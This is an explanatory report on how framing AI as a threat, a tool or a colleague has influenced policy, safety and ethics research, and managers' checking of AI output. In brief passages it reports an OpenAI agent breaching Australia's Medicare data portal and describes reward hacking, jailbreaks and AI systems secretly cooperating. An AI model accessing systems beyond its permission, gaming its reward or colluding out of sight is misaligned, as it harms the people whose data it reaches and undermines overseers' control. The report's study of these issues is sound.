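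Journalists were using *Terminator* references in stories about autonomous weapons as early as 2007. A group of concerned scientists later asked established disarmament organisations for help, but they refused because of the hype, worried that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of exploiting Hollywood fears. The campaign against these weapons did not start until 2013.

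By then the campaigners had decided to accept the nickname and move on quickly. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter that science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned it. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. The campaigners talked to governments about the laws of war, above all whether a machine could distinguish soldiers from civilians.

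Delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* on the floor. Sceptics of a ban were the ones who brought up science fiction, to portray the campaign as hysterical. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead.

Carpenter relied partly on the accounts of campaigners, who have an obvious reason to say that law motivated them more than films did. But she also watched the meeting, and the delay is hard to explain if the Terminator image was helping the campaigners. The legal objections would also have been reason enough to act without any film. Reynolds cites research that found science fiction did provide campaigners with narratives. Both accounts can be true if the stories helped campaigners explain the issue to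 the public but made it harder for diplomats to take the issue seriously.

The survey experiments found that the label had little effect on what Americans thought of the weapons. Maas writes that vivid descriptions of injuries helped campaigners win bans on blinding lasers and landmines, but were less successful with killer robots. One possible reason is that landmines had already maimed people, whereas the robots were still mostly hypothetical.

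### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden wasn't already worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

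Reed's remark is much weaker evidence than the record on Reagan, since he did not say that the film led Biden to ask for anything, though people sometimes retell this as the moment when a film produced an AI policy. In the same interview, Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how three seconds of someone's voice could become an entire fake conversation. Boak and O'Brien connect those fakes, and the fear of phone scams against older people, to the part of the order on labelling AI-generated content.

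The timing also suggests that the film had little influence on the executive order. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. By 21 July, when the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced safety promises from seven companies, officials were already developing the order, according to MeriTalk. Biden had met civil-society groups about AI in San Francisco in June, and his cabinet and scientific advisers each discussed AI at two meetings before he signed the order.

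Other causes were enough to produce an executive order without the film. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, civil-rights groups and unions were pressing the administration, and Biden believed the government had reacted too late to social media. At the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of protecting the public from potential harm while ensuring that everyone could enjoy AI's benefits (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). The film may have made Biden more worried about AI, but there is no good evidence that it changed the order's provisions or timing.

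### The extinction statement and Bletchley Park

Britain's government changed its emphasis in 2023 after a warning from experts, rather than a film. In March it had set out a "pro-innovation" approach with few new rules. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, and the next day *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as keen on light-touch regulation. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the statement on social media and, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, said the government was looking at it "very carefully". In June he announced a global summit on AI safety for that autumn.

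There is direct evidence that Sunak used the warning. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) reports that he surprised the heads of leading AI companies at a meeting by asking why they had signed such a worrying declaration. He also invited them to the summit and got them to agree to let officials test new models before release. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given before the summit, Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. In a transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he quotes the extinction statement and then tells people not to lose sleep over the risk.

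But the government had started work before the statement came out. In April it announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI, and TIME also reports that the task force was in place a month before Sunak met the company heads. Downing Street announced a meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared. If that is the meeting TIME describes, either Sunak heard about the statement early or TIME's two sources combined separate conversations.

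Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit. ChatGPT had made AI urgent for governments, and Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* describes the event as an attempt at global leadership in an area important to Britain. A summit held for those reasons could have been about medicine or economic growth. The extinction statement helps explain why this one was about the dangers of the most capable models. Gill says the summit attracted criticism for this "doom-laden" focus.

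Countries attending the summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, agreed on a declaration about the opportunities and risks of AI and the need to cooperate on safety. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for safe development. The summit did not lead directly to a British law on advanced AI. Computer Weekly reports that Sunak asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Instead of legislating, he set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. The warning seems to have influenced what the government investigated more than what it prohibited.

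### "Opportunity" and "security" in 2025

Fifteen months after Bletchley, governments were describing AI very differently. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and public benefit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and spoke about opportunity instead. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

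Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised threats such as cyberattacks, fraud and chemical weapons, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

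The US decision to change course came before Vance's speech. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The change of government is enough to explain the repeal. The word "opportunity" did not cause the new policy, though it described the policy well and may have helped to win allies for it.

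Daniel Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* finds that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful in getting people to discuss social and ethical questions. In US federal policy, however, they only added those questions to an existing strategy based on economic and geopolitical goals, and that strategy remained when a new administration stopped emphasising ethics. At the state level, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* traces how AI policymaking that at first looked bipartisan became divided between the parties.

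A change of party cannot fully explain why the UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, so it might have been expected to keep the word "safety". Its plans for economic growth and its wish to stay close to Washington are both plausible reasons for the new name, but the dates alone cannot show how much either mattered.

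The institute still kept some of the work that "safety" had covered. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research into preventing misalignment. The new name probably affected work on bias more, which the government had explicitly placed outside the institute's focus. Researchers could measure the effect of renaming a body like this by comparing its budget, staff and tests before and after the change.

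### Two bills and a breach in 2026

By late 2026 Congress was again considering rules for advanced AI, despite the talk of opportunity. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought this bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to revise that wording.

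Both sides in this dispute accept that an AI model could be dangerous enough to block. They disagree about who must prove it, how certain the danger must be and whether states may go further. Threat framing may have helped get a safety bill written, but it doesn't determine where legislators should put the burden of proof. Critics who say that threat talk serves AI companies will see Anthropic's bill as support for their view, though a company can help write weak rules however AI is framed.

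Australia's proposed AI rules followed a real incident. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

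Judged by the three questions, the incident is a more likely explanation here than any story. The breach came first, the prime minister referred to it directly, and a foreign company's software getting into health data would worry most governments even without films about AI. The three-month delay was a separate grievance. Australian politicians had also heard warnings about AI for years, so the warnings alone don't easily explain why a crackdown was on the agenda in November.

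Framing could still have influenced how strongly the government reacted. Officials could have treated the breach as a supplier's security failure, which fits the tool frame and points to fines and faster reporting, or as a machine escaping its owner's control, which points to limits on what agents may do. A minor breach by a human hacker might have received much less attention. To separate the incident's effect from the story's, researchers could compare Australia's response with its response to ordinary data breaches of a similar size and check whether the new rules apply only to AI.

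## Have the framings changed what researchers study?

Framing might affect research before it affects law, because a research group can change its subject much more easily than a parliament can change a law. Researchers who see AI as a threat look for ways to prevent, detect and contain harmful behaviour, while those who see it as a colleague study how people and machines divide a job, coordinate and understand each other. But a researcher can also adopt a frame after choosing the work, to justify it to a funder.

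### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set superintelligence aside. They thought such extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion and could make it speculative and imprecise. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and their main example was an office-cleaning robot.

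The robot illustrates five problems. It might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean (a side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision (reward hacking). It should keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask people about every object (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

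The first two problems, like the paperclip machine's behaviour, come from a badly specified goal, but researchers could study them in existing software.

This change of subject makes it hard to measure how much concern about existential risk has influenced research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk explicitly and at length. Most of the relevant work also applies to smaller safety problems, so researchers tend to use those to explain it. Counting papers that mention extinction will therefore miss work by researchers who worry about extinction but write about smaller problems, such as broken vases.

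### A robot that has to learn the goal

Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the same danger and developed a model of cooperation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that a human and a robot play together. Both score points according to what the human wants, but at the start only the human knows what that is. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

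In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human's preference between the two is a number θ between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human goes first and can make only two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human barely prefers paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that took the two paperclips for an expert's choice would learn only that θ is above 0.5. If it started out thinking every value equally likely, its best guess would now be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, a robot that expects to be taught can infer that the preference is nearly even and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in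 the second.

The human teaches and the robot learns without being programmed to, because doing so raises both their scores. The method resembles an experienced worker training a new one, but it was motivated partly by the danger of a powerful machine with the wrong objective. The robot is also a very junior colleague, because it works only toward the human's goals.

Later researchers have built on the game. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues had the robot serve several people, who may gain by misleading it about what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still studies a robot that doesn't initially know the human's objective.

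### One vase, two approaches

The vase example shows how the two agendas can lead to different solutions. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising the robot for changing its surroundings. The simplest penalty measures how much the room has changed from its starting state, but then the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

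*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treated the vase as a clue to what people want. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it. The researchers compared their method with two kinds of penalty in small simulated worlds. Two of them had helped create the first assistance game.

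| Task | Penalty for any change | Penalty for closing off options | Inferring Alice's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| See that Alice picks apples, and help | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery without being told | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
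| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second task, the robot with the simplest penalty breaks the train to stop it from moving. Both penalties make a robot cautious, so it leaves useful jobs undone. The robot that infers Alice's wishes is more helpful, but it breaks the last vase because it can't learn anything about that vase from her movements. These tests used simple worlds whose rules the robot already knew, so the table is weak evidence of which method would work better in a real office.

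The frames also did not divide the researchers into separate camps. Amodei and colleagues list both the penalties and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as possible remedies for side effects.

### Names with a purpose

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues were unusually open about choosing a name for its effect. They wrote that "Cooperative AI" tells people what the research is meant to achieve for society, unlike labels such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory".

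Dafoe and colleagues also argued for more research on situations where interests partly conflict, as they do between drivers merging on a busy road. Many of AI's famous successes were in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Using keywords to sort papers, they estimated that 10 to 15 percent of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to work on such games, compared with 2 percent in economics. If someone repeated the count today and found a lower figure for machine learning, that would be some evidence that the agenda had changed what researchers study.

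Dafoe and colleagues' idea of cooperation differs from the one in the assistance game. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a machine serves a person whose wishes take priority. Cooperative AI is mostly about "horizontal" problems, in which several parties' wishes count and the parties must bargain, build trust and keep promises. They also warn that machines could use the same skills to exclude or coerce others.

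The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes AI as a military tool in one sentence and a teammate in the next. The National Academies expected AI to remain unable to work alone in many complex situations, so people would have to manage it carefully. *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, a review of the report, quotes the committee's remark that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". For example, soldiers and pilots on the same mission have different immediate goals, and those goals change if the enemy leaves.

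The colleague frame is probably not the main reason for that research programme. The National Academies trace the study's background to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and in their agenda (National Academies, 2021) they set out to identify what knowledge was missing for "future Air Force mission capability". A sponsor that already planned to put AI beside its pilots would have needed research on how the two work together, whatever it called the software.

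Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, extended the word "alignment" to cover people. They reviewed more than 400 papers and criticised researchers for treating alignment as a fixed, one-way process in which AI adjusts to people. They added a second process, "aligning humans to AI", which they define as helping people to understand and criticise AI as well as to work with it and adapt to it. Their review also lists existential risk among the challenges, so they still considered AI a possible threat while using the colleague framing.

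### How much "teaming" involves a team?

A popular term can spread faster than the research it describes. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) collected 252 papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords. They excluded 111 that used the phrase only to refer to the performance of a system that included people and AI, with no further information about the set-up.

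They then examined 54 experiments. In 18 of them, people accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation, as they would with an ordinary decision aid. The AI advised in 32 studies and managed others in two, while people managed in 20. Some experiments did involve shared work, such as preparing meals in the video game *Overcooked*.

Hughes and Habli searched for only one phrase, so they will have missed older military research on "human-autonomy teaming". Their results still show that the number of papers about AI teammates is a poor measure of how much researchers study teamwork.

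### Did talk of extinction take money from present harms?

In experiments, headlines about extinction did not make the public less worried about AI's present harms. Research funding is different, because money a foundation spends on one risk cannot also be spent on another. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued that putting hypothetical existential harms first shifts resources and lawmakers' attention away from existing harms.

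Grants to her own organisation had recently grown. The table shows grants from the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, before and after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. They went to the league and to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms.

| Recipient | 2021 grant | Per year | August 2023 grant | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $0.11m | $1.33m over 3 years | $0.44m |
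| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00m over 3 years | $0.33m | $1.10m over 2 years | $0.55m |

On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable.

These figures are evidence against a sudden loss of funding, but they don't rule out a slower one. Foundations may take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before the warnings. Both recipients were well known, and smaller groups may have done worse. ChatGPT had also made every AI issue more prominent, and funding might have risen further if nobody had talked about extinction.

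Public attention followed a similar pattern. Searches for prominent critics of present harms mostly held steady or rose after the warnings, and several of those critics gained Twitter followers faster. In a simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onward, higher interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, and had no clear link with most other topics. The model assumes that no unmeasured event affected several of these topics at once, which is hard to believe because GPT-4 was released the same spring as the warnings. More searches also do not mean more funding for researchers.

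Government attention was more mixed. President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, while three of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley Park summit covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained this focus by saying that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. He now thinks the two camps' campaigns have often helped each other. Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint, that fixes for short-term problems draw money and talent away from their own work.

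### What the publication counts show

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted safety and ethics papers at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. The ethics category covers most work on present harms.

Ethics research was clearly not small compared with safety research at these 12 conferences, although two of them exist largely for ethics papers. But a six-year total cannot show whether one field grew at the other's expense. Safety is also much broader than existential risk, so even a fall in ethics papers would not show that talk of extinction had caused it.

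Safety and ethics together made up only about 6 percent of the 102,329 papers at the conferences. If safety gained 100 papers drawn evenly from all other AI research, ethics would lose about three. The real loss could be larger, because people who care about AI's effects on society are more likely than most to be choosing between the two fields. Still, most of the people safety could recruit were working in neither.

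Roytburg and Miller emphasise how separate the fields are, with 83 percent of collaborations between authors in the same category, but their data suggest the separation is only partial. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had a mixed record. Of safety and ethics specialists, 16.9 percent could reach each other within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

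The AI ethics and AI safety literatures look further apart in what they discuss. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used an AI model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and found that 95.4 percent did not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's framing outright, and most of those were from ethics. The model's individual scores often differed from the researchers' at first, so the counts for small categories are uncertain. The overall pattern is clearer, with 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never mentioning the other field. These figures don't show whether either field takes funding from the other.

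### Who counts as a safety researcher?

The threat frame could also discourage people from working on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying the field closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They say this may also mislead the public about what the field does and lead people who doubt that risk to oppose safety measures in general.

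They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show how much this view leaves out. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. Papers that dealt directly with existential risk were a small part of the smallest group.

The review's method made a broad result likely. Its search covered AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. It left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that useful safety work doesn't depend on believing in extinction risk. It has no count of researchers who stayed away because of the framing, so the claim about exclusion remains plausible but untested.

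### Other reasons research changed

New capabilities explain much of the growth in safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safety publications had increased since 2016 and partly credited the spread of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Amodei and colleagues gave similar reasons for their agenda, citing more autonomous systems and more complex environments. Some topics, such as monitoring a language model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, could hardly have existed before models reasoned in writing.

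Safety researchers and ethics researchers have both studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. When people with such different frames work on the same known weakness, the weakness itself explains why they study it better than either frame does.

The best evidence that framing matters is that ethics and safety researchers kept studying some different topics. Ethics researchers wrote about software that manages workers and about people who have no way to appeal an automated decision. Safety researchers wrote about AI systems that improve themselves or secretly work together. Both groups had access to much the same technology, so capabilities alone can't explain the difference. But people also choose a field because of what already worries them. Someone angry about biased hiring software will probably send a paper to an ethics conference, and would have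 written about hiring however AI was framed.

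## Do people check an AI's work less carefully when it is called a colleague?

An office can start calling its software a colleague much faster than a research field can change direction. This matters for safety because many safeguards depend on a person who reads what an AI has produced and then approves or rejects it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but this achieves little if those people stop reading the output.

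*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical finance department with an AI employee called Heath Ledger. It matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, but a manager has to approve any payment before it is made. A manager who thought of Heath Ledger as a member of staff might feel that its mistakes were its own, but would probably feel responsible for them if they thought of it as a kind of spreadsheet. However, people often check a new colleague's work closely, so calling the AI a colleague could also make managers more careful.

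### Planted errors and an employee called ALEX-3

Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested the label's effect on managers in human resources and finance, most of them American. They surveyed 1,261 managers in January 2026. About a week later, 857 of those managers took part in the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

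Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. A third read that a human employee called Alex had written them.

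Across the whole sample, the label had no detectable effect on any main outcome. Managers caught about 41 percent of the planted errors whether they thought a tool or ALEX-3 had written the documents.

The result that reached the news comes from the 23 percent of managers who had said in the earlier survey that their company listed AI agents on its organisation or work charts. The table compares them with the rest. The figures for the AI employee are the tool group's average plus the estimated effect of the label.

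| Outcome | AI on chart: tool | AI on chart: AI employee | Other firms: tool | Other firms: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% | 44% |
| Flagged passages that were real errors | 70% | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Asked for further review | 50% | 72% | 45% | 42% |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | 42% | 62% | 62% |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 19% | 27% | 12% | 14% |

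Managers at firms with AI on the org chart caught 3.7 of every ten planted errors when the AI was labeled a tool and 3.0 when it was labeled an employee. Wiles and colleagues do not say how many errors each document contained, but if each had five, these managers would miss one more error in about every three documents under the employee label.

### What happens to the errors they miss

Requests for further review rose from 50 to 72 percent, which is the 44 percent increase reported in headlines. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, called this "passing the buck" in an interview for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). But a request for review also means a second person reads the document and could catch errors the first manager missed.

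Suppose a second reviewer catches 37 percent of the errors the first one missed. Out of ten errors, managers in the tool group catch 3.7, and a second reviewer who steps in in half of cases adds about 1.2 on average. Managers in the AI-employee group catch 3.0, and a second reviewer who steps in in 72 percent of cases adds about 1.9. Both totals are about 4.9, but the company pays for 22 more second reviews per 100 managers in the AI-employee group. If the second reviewer also thinks of ALEX-3 as an employee and catches only 30 percent of the remaining errors, that group's total falls to about 4.5.

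Nearly every manager wanted a second review when it was free, so the researchers tied requests to reward tickets. Managers who asked for a review won tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. At firms with AI on their organizational chart, the employee label made managers' choices match their performance better, by about 17 percentage points. Many of these managers had done badly and were right to ask for help.

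### How firm is the finding?

The finding comes from a small group of managers. If 23 percent of those who submitted their reviews came from firms with AI on the organizational chart, only about 55 of them were assigned to each label. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the true drop in errors caught could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.3 in every ten.

The researchers registered the experiment before it began. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists three labels, five kinds of outcome and an expected sample of about 790, all of which match the experiment they ran. It doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. But they asked about the charts before the experiment, so the label could not have influenced the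 answers.

Wiles and colleagues also divided the sample by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of those divisions produced the same pattern. They take this as evidence that the chart itself matters, rather than enthusiasm for AI or the size of the firm. But they tried at least four divisions, including the one by chart, and any of them could have shown an effect by chance. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of firm has a p-value of about 0.03, and four independent tries would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11 percent of the time. For review requests, the p-value is about 0.004 and the equivalent chance is under 2 percent, so that finding is more secure.

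Even if the pattern is real, its cause is unclear, because the researchers did not randomise which companies put AI on the chart. Those companies were larger and encouraged AI use more, and their managers took less responsibility even when the AI was called a tool. Listing an agent on the chart may make managers careless, or something else about these companies may make their managers respond to the label.

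The two descriptions of the AI also differed in how long it had been in use. Managers in the tool group had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People might check an AI less carefully after six months than when it is new, whatever it is called. However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers at firms with AI on the chart caught no fewer errors in Alex's work than in the tool's.

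### Why some reports say 18 percent

Wiles and colleagues report that error detection fell by 16 percent, but this figure is for F1, a score that also penalises false alarms. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of real errors caught and the share of flagged passages that are real errors. The average F1 score fell from 0.44 to about 0.37. The share of errors caught fell from 0.37 to about 0.30, a relative drop of about 19 percent.

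According to BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, managers identified 18 percent fewer errors. That figure probably counts errors caught instead of the combined score, and a small revision to the analysis could explain the remaining difference. Human Resources Director describes a July version of the research paper that still gives about 16 percent.

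The missing context is more likely to mislead readers than the two points. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) reports the 18 percent as if it applied to everyone in the study, although the label had no detectable effect on most of the managers. Rogelberg does much the same, and adds that the employee label made people 7 percent more worried about losing their jobs to AI. The March draft reports no such effect in the experiment. Only the survey found more worry, among managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee. That is a correlation, and anxious workplaces may differ in many other ways.

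### Trusting a teammate

Companies often call AI a colleague because they hope staff will accept it more readily. An experiment by Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta suggests they may be right. The researchers had 778 people work with a commercial language model in real time, describing it to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. People trusted the model more when it was described as a teammate, and the tone of their conversations with it was more positive. Because the participants used a real program, this is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about an imaginary one.

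We can't tell how carefully people check an AI's work from how much they trust it, though. More trust saves time when the AI is rarely wrong but lets mistakes through when it is often wrong. Calling AI a teammate doesn't always make it more appealing, either. Kropp and colleagues found that describing AI as an employee did not meaningfully increase managers' intention to adopt it.

Three studies published together in 2026 help explain the mixed results by separating people who see AI as a teammate from people who were only told that it is one. The first surveyed 751 American workers who used AI at least weekly. Those who already thought of their AI as a teammate were more likely to credit it with a mind, and people who credited it with a mind tended to trust it more and find it more useful.

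The other two studies randomly assigned the label in an imaginary workplace. In one, 485 students read about a newcomer to their team, either a person or an AI, who joined as a "teammate" or as "support". The label had no detectable effect on how they saw a human newcomer. Students rated an AI "teammate" slightly more capable of planning and acting towards goals than an AI "support", by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

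In the last study, 505 students read about an AI "tool" or an AI "teammate", a stronger contrast that had two opposing effects. Students tended to see the teammate as having more of a mind, and those who did rated it as more useful and were more willing to work with it. But among students who saw the AI as having the same degree of mind, the teammate label lowered ratings of usefulness, ease of use and willingness to work with it by 0.27 to 0.42 points. On two of those three measures, the overall difference between the labels was too small to detect. The researchers suggest that the word "teammate" may also make people feel threatened.

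That split depends on a statistical model, because the researchers randomised only the label, not how much of a mind students saw in the AI. Even so, the results are a reason for caution if a company plans to rename its software after reading that workers with AI "teammates" are content. Those workers may have called the program a teammate because it already suited them.

### When the label changes nothing

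Calling an AI a teammate doesn't always make people see it as one. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked people in Germany to imagine a working day with an AI described as either a teammate or a tool. Of the 217 participants left after exclusions, about 150 read about an AI and the rest read about a human assistant. Both AI groups saw the AI as closer to a tool than a teammate. On a scale from 1 for a tool to 100 for a teammate, the teammate group placed it at 31 and the tool group at 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

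The sample was small enough that the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 11 points on that scale. But if the label didn't change what people believed, the experiment couldn't test the effect of seeing AI as a colleague. The description of ALEX-3 may likewise not have changed the beliefs of managers whose firms had never put an AI on a chart.

Hoffmann and colleagues then compared participants by how they themselves saw the AI. Those who saw it as a teammate felt a much stronger bond with it. But the two measures overlap, because participants said whether they and the AI formed "a social unit" for one measure and whether they had a good relationship for the other.

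Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, also found that a short introduction had little effect. They gave 280 Italians a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu, then asked how far they would trust AI in six situations. Neither text about AI raised trust detectably above the level in the tiramisu group. Trust depended much more on what the AI was used for, and was lowest for personal relationships. The result suggests that short introductions in general have little effect on trust, but none of the texts called AI a colleague, so the study did not test that label.

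### Who gets the blame

People may feel less need to look for mistakes in an AI colleague's work if they blame the AI for them. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a firm with an agent called Kevin, where staff ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

However, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people can hold a human more responsible for a mistake when the human's teammate is an AI rather than another person. Across four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a person in a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The person's teammate was either another person or an AI, and the story didn't show which of the two was at fault.

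In the first study, participants imagined being on the team. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a person. In the other three studies, the human's share was 9 to 14 points higher with an AI partner, whether participants were judging themselves or somebody else. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, but the same result in four separate samples is unlikely to be due to chance.

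Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while the main result from Wiles and colleagues, that managers blamed themselves less, compares two descriptions of an AI. This difference may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. Wiles and colleagues also compared ALEX-3 with the human Alex. At firms without AI on the chart, managers took about 4 points more responsibility for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's. This is in the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, although the difference could be due to chance. At firms with AI on the chart, managers took about 6 points less responsibility for ALEX-3's work.

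Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation for their result may also explain the exception. Participants held the human more responsible because they thought the AI had less autonomy, meaning less freedom to act otherwise. A company that gives an agent a job title, a place on the organization chart and some authority gives its staff a reason to see it as more autonomous. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why the employee label shifted blame only where it matched the AI's actual role in the company.

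### Why people might check less

Shifted blame is one of three main explanations for careless checking. The second is social loafing, in which people put in less effort in a group than they would alone. The third is perceived mind, in which a colleague's name and title lead people to think the AI understands, so they trust its judgement.

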